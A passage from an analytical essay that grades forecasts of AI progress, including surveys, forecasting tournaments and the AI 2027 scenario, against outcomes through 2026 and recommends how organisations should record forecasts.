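Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is easier to score because she published a full range. On January 14, her median for the longest 50% horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. After Opus 4.6 came out, she called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November update reported a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, which matches her original 80th percentile. With a few weeks of the year left, her first forecast looks somewhat low and her revision too high, though the new tasks make both judgements uncertain.

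### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people for the end of 2025 with what happened. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected the forecasts and recruited participants mostly through X and its newsletter. The participants were unusually optimistic about the technology, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

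The last column below is actual progress divided by forecast progress, so 1 means the forecast was right. It uses an S-shaped scale for benchmarks that report percentages, because a gain from 85% to 95% is harder than one from 45% to 55%. It uses a logarithmic scale for revenue and public concern.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual progress divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
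| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.5 |
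| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

The starting values affect these scores. The survey first gave 55% for SWE-bench Verified and updated it weeks later, after OpenAI's o3 had scored 71.7%. Progress was 0.7 times the forecast when measured from 55%, instead of 0.5. The starting revenue figure was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

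Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench forecast was low because some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. It bases this on the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score is

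$$\frac{0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.7^2}{3} \approx 0.26,$$

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. OpenAI also raised its biology rating as a precaution, so that question partly tested whether people could predict the company's caution.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Across questions on three language-model benchmarks and AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the gold-medal performance alone, which AI achieved in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts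 gave 8.6%.

The participants expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, individuals did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the formula. An organisation that pays for expert forecasts should therefore also record the result of a simple extrapolation.

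The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In spring 2026 it asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast.

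The experts' median forecast for reaching an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the ratio is the same for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is already about eight hours.

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven famous questions, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

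*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If OpenAI's solution counts, that forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but it would have got the same score if the solution had come in 2039. Also asking for the probability by 2027, 2030 and 2035 would have shown how wrong the experts were about the timing.

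### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its authors included many figures so that readers could check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of those authors, measures how fast reality moved compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading company reached $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

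In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, which they didn't want to count so heavily. They later collected more data, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

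The individual results varied more than these averages suggest:

- SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had $38 billion for the largest company.
- In February, 80% time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

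The last result also shows why grading a forecast early can mislead. The model's central version predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably nearer eight hours. A curve that bends upwards looks much like a steady trend at first, so being on pace in February was weak evidence that the curve would bend.

The authors moved their expected dates later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he moved it again, to November 2027.

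### The speed-up nobody expected

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to provide a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's November figures for Anthropic imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times, an increase in speed two to five times as large as Greenblatt expected. If the true figure is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, his forecast was roughly right.

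A scorer also has to compare figures for the same quantity. In April, Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This estimate measures engineers' speed, while METR's figure measures overall progress, so the two aren't directly comparable even though they look close. By the earlier calculation, a labour gain of that size makes overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast.

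The AI 2027 team had a result similar to Greenblatt's. In August, they used their model to forecast how much AI would be speeding up progress in November 2026. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario was therefore too fast on horizons and valuations but too slow on the acceleration of research, which matters most for its prediction about superintelligence.

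### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Nearly all the forecasters underestimated recent progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, followed by AI experts. Todd found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. He predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, but it reached 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts improved.

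Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate on the whole about benchmarks than about AI's effects in the world, where forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. People seem to underestimate what AI companies can build and sell, and they sometimes expect everyone else to react sooner than they do.

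This pattern predates the current boom. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set commissioned in 2019 and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

### Why good scores are weak evidence

Most of these forecasts cover the same two years, so they are far from independent. Someone who guessed in early 2025 that the faster trend would continue would have done well on time horizons, FrontierMath and revenue from that one guess, but might do badly if progress slows in 2027. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

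The outcomes used to score a forecast can also change after the forecast is made. Epoch AI first scored OSWorld at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks, so nobody could score the survey's question about it. AI 2027 graded research speed-ups as behind schedule partly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

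People also remember the forecasts that came true more than the ones that didn't. Grading every forecast corrects for this. The annual State of AI Report does so and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. That record is honest, but its 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting easier things.

A forecast can change what happens. If a company expects a dangerous hacking model and strengthens its defences, the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Companies may also train their models to reach a closely watched benchmark score. AI 2027 partly addresses this problem by making its forecasts conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies cause such a slowdown in 2027, those forecasts can't be scored, which is better than counting them as misses.

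### What to write down at the time

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by keeping a dated record of each forecast. The example below uses the invented developer whose best model can complete 8-hour tasks and whose security work takes nine months.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | 50% horizon of our best internal model, version 2 of the software tasks |
| Starting point | 8 hours (interval 5 to 14), measured on March 3 |
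| Forecast | 64 hours: 10% by September, 50% by next March, 90% by the March after |
| Method | Four-month doubling, from our last five models |
| Main alternative | Seven-month doubling, which makes the median nine months later |
| Conditions | No pause in training |
| Decision | Start the security work now, because the chance of a crossing before it is ready is above 9% |
| If the tasks change | Test five older models on both versions and convert the forecast |
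| Scoring | An outside reviewer, every six months |

The record should include the decision and the reason for it, because a decision can be sound even when the forecast behind it was wrong. If the crossing takes three years, the forecast was too fast, but starting early may still have been right given the consequences of being late. To judge that, a reviewer needs to know which probability the company used and what would have changed its decision. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay, similarly states in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts.

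The organisation should keep every version of a forecast, including those it never published. If it overwrites the old estimate each time a model comes out, only forecasts made shortly before the event will remain, and the organisation will look more accurate than it was. A company that wants to keep its plans from competitors can give the record to an outside reviewer and publish the scores later. Anthropic has taken the first step by giving METR forecasts of a future model's results during the autumn investigation. Once that model exists, METR could publish how close the forecasts came without revealing how Anthropic made them.
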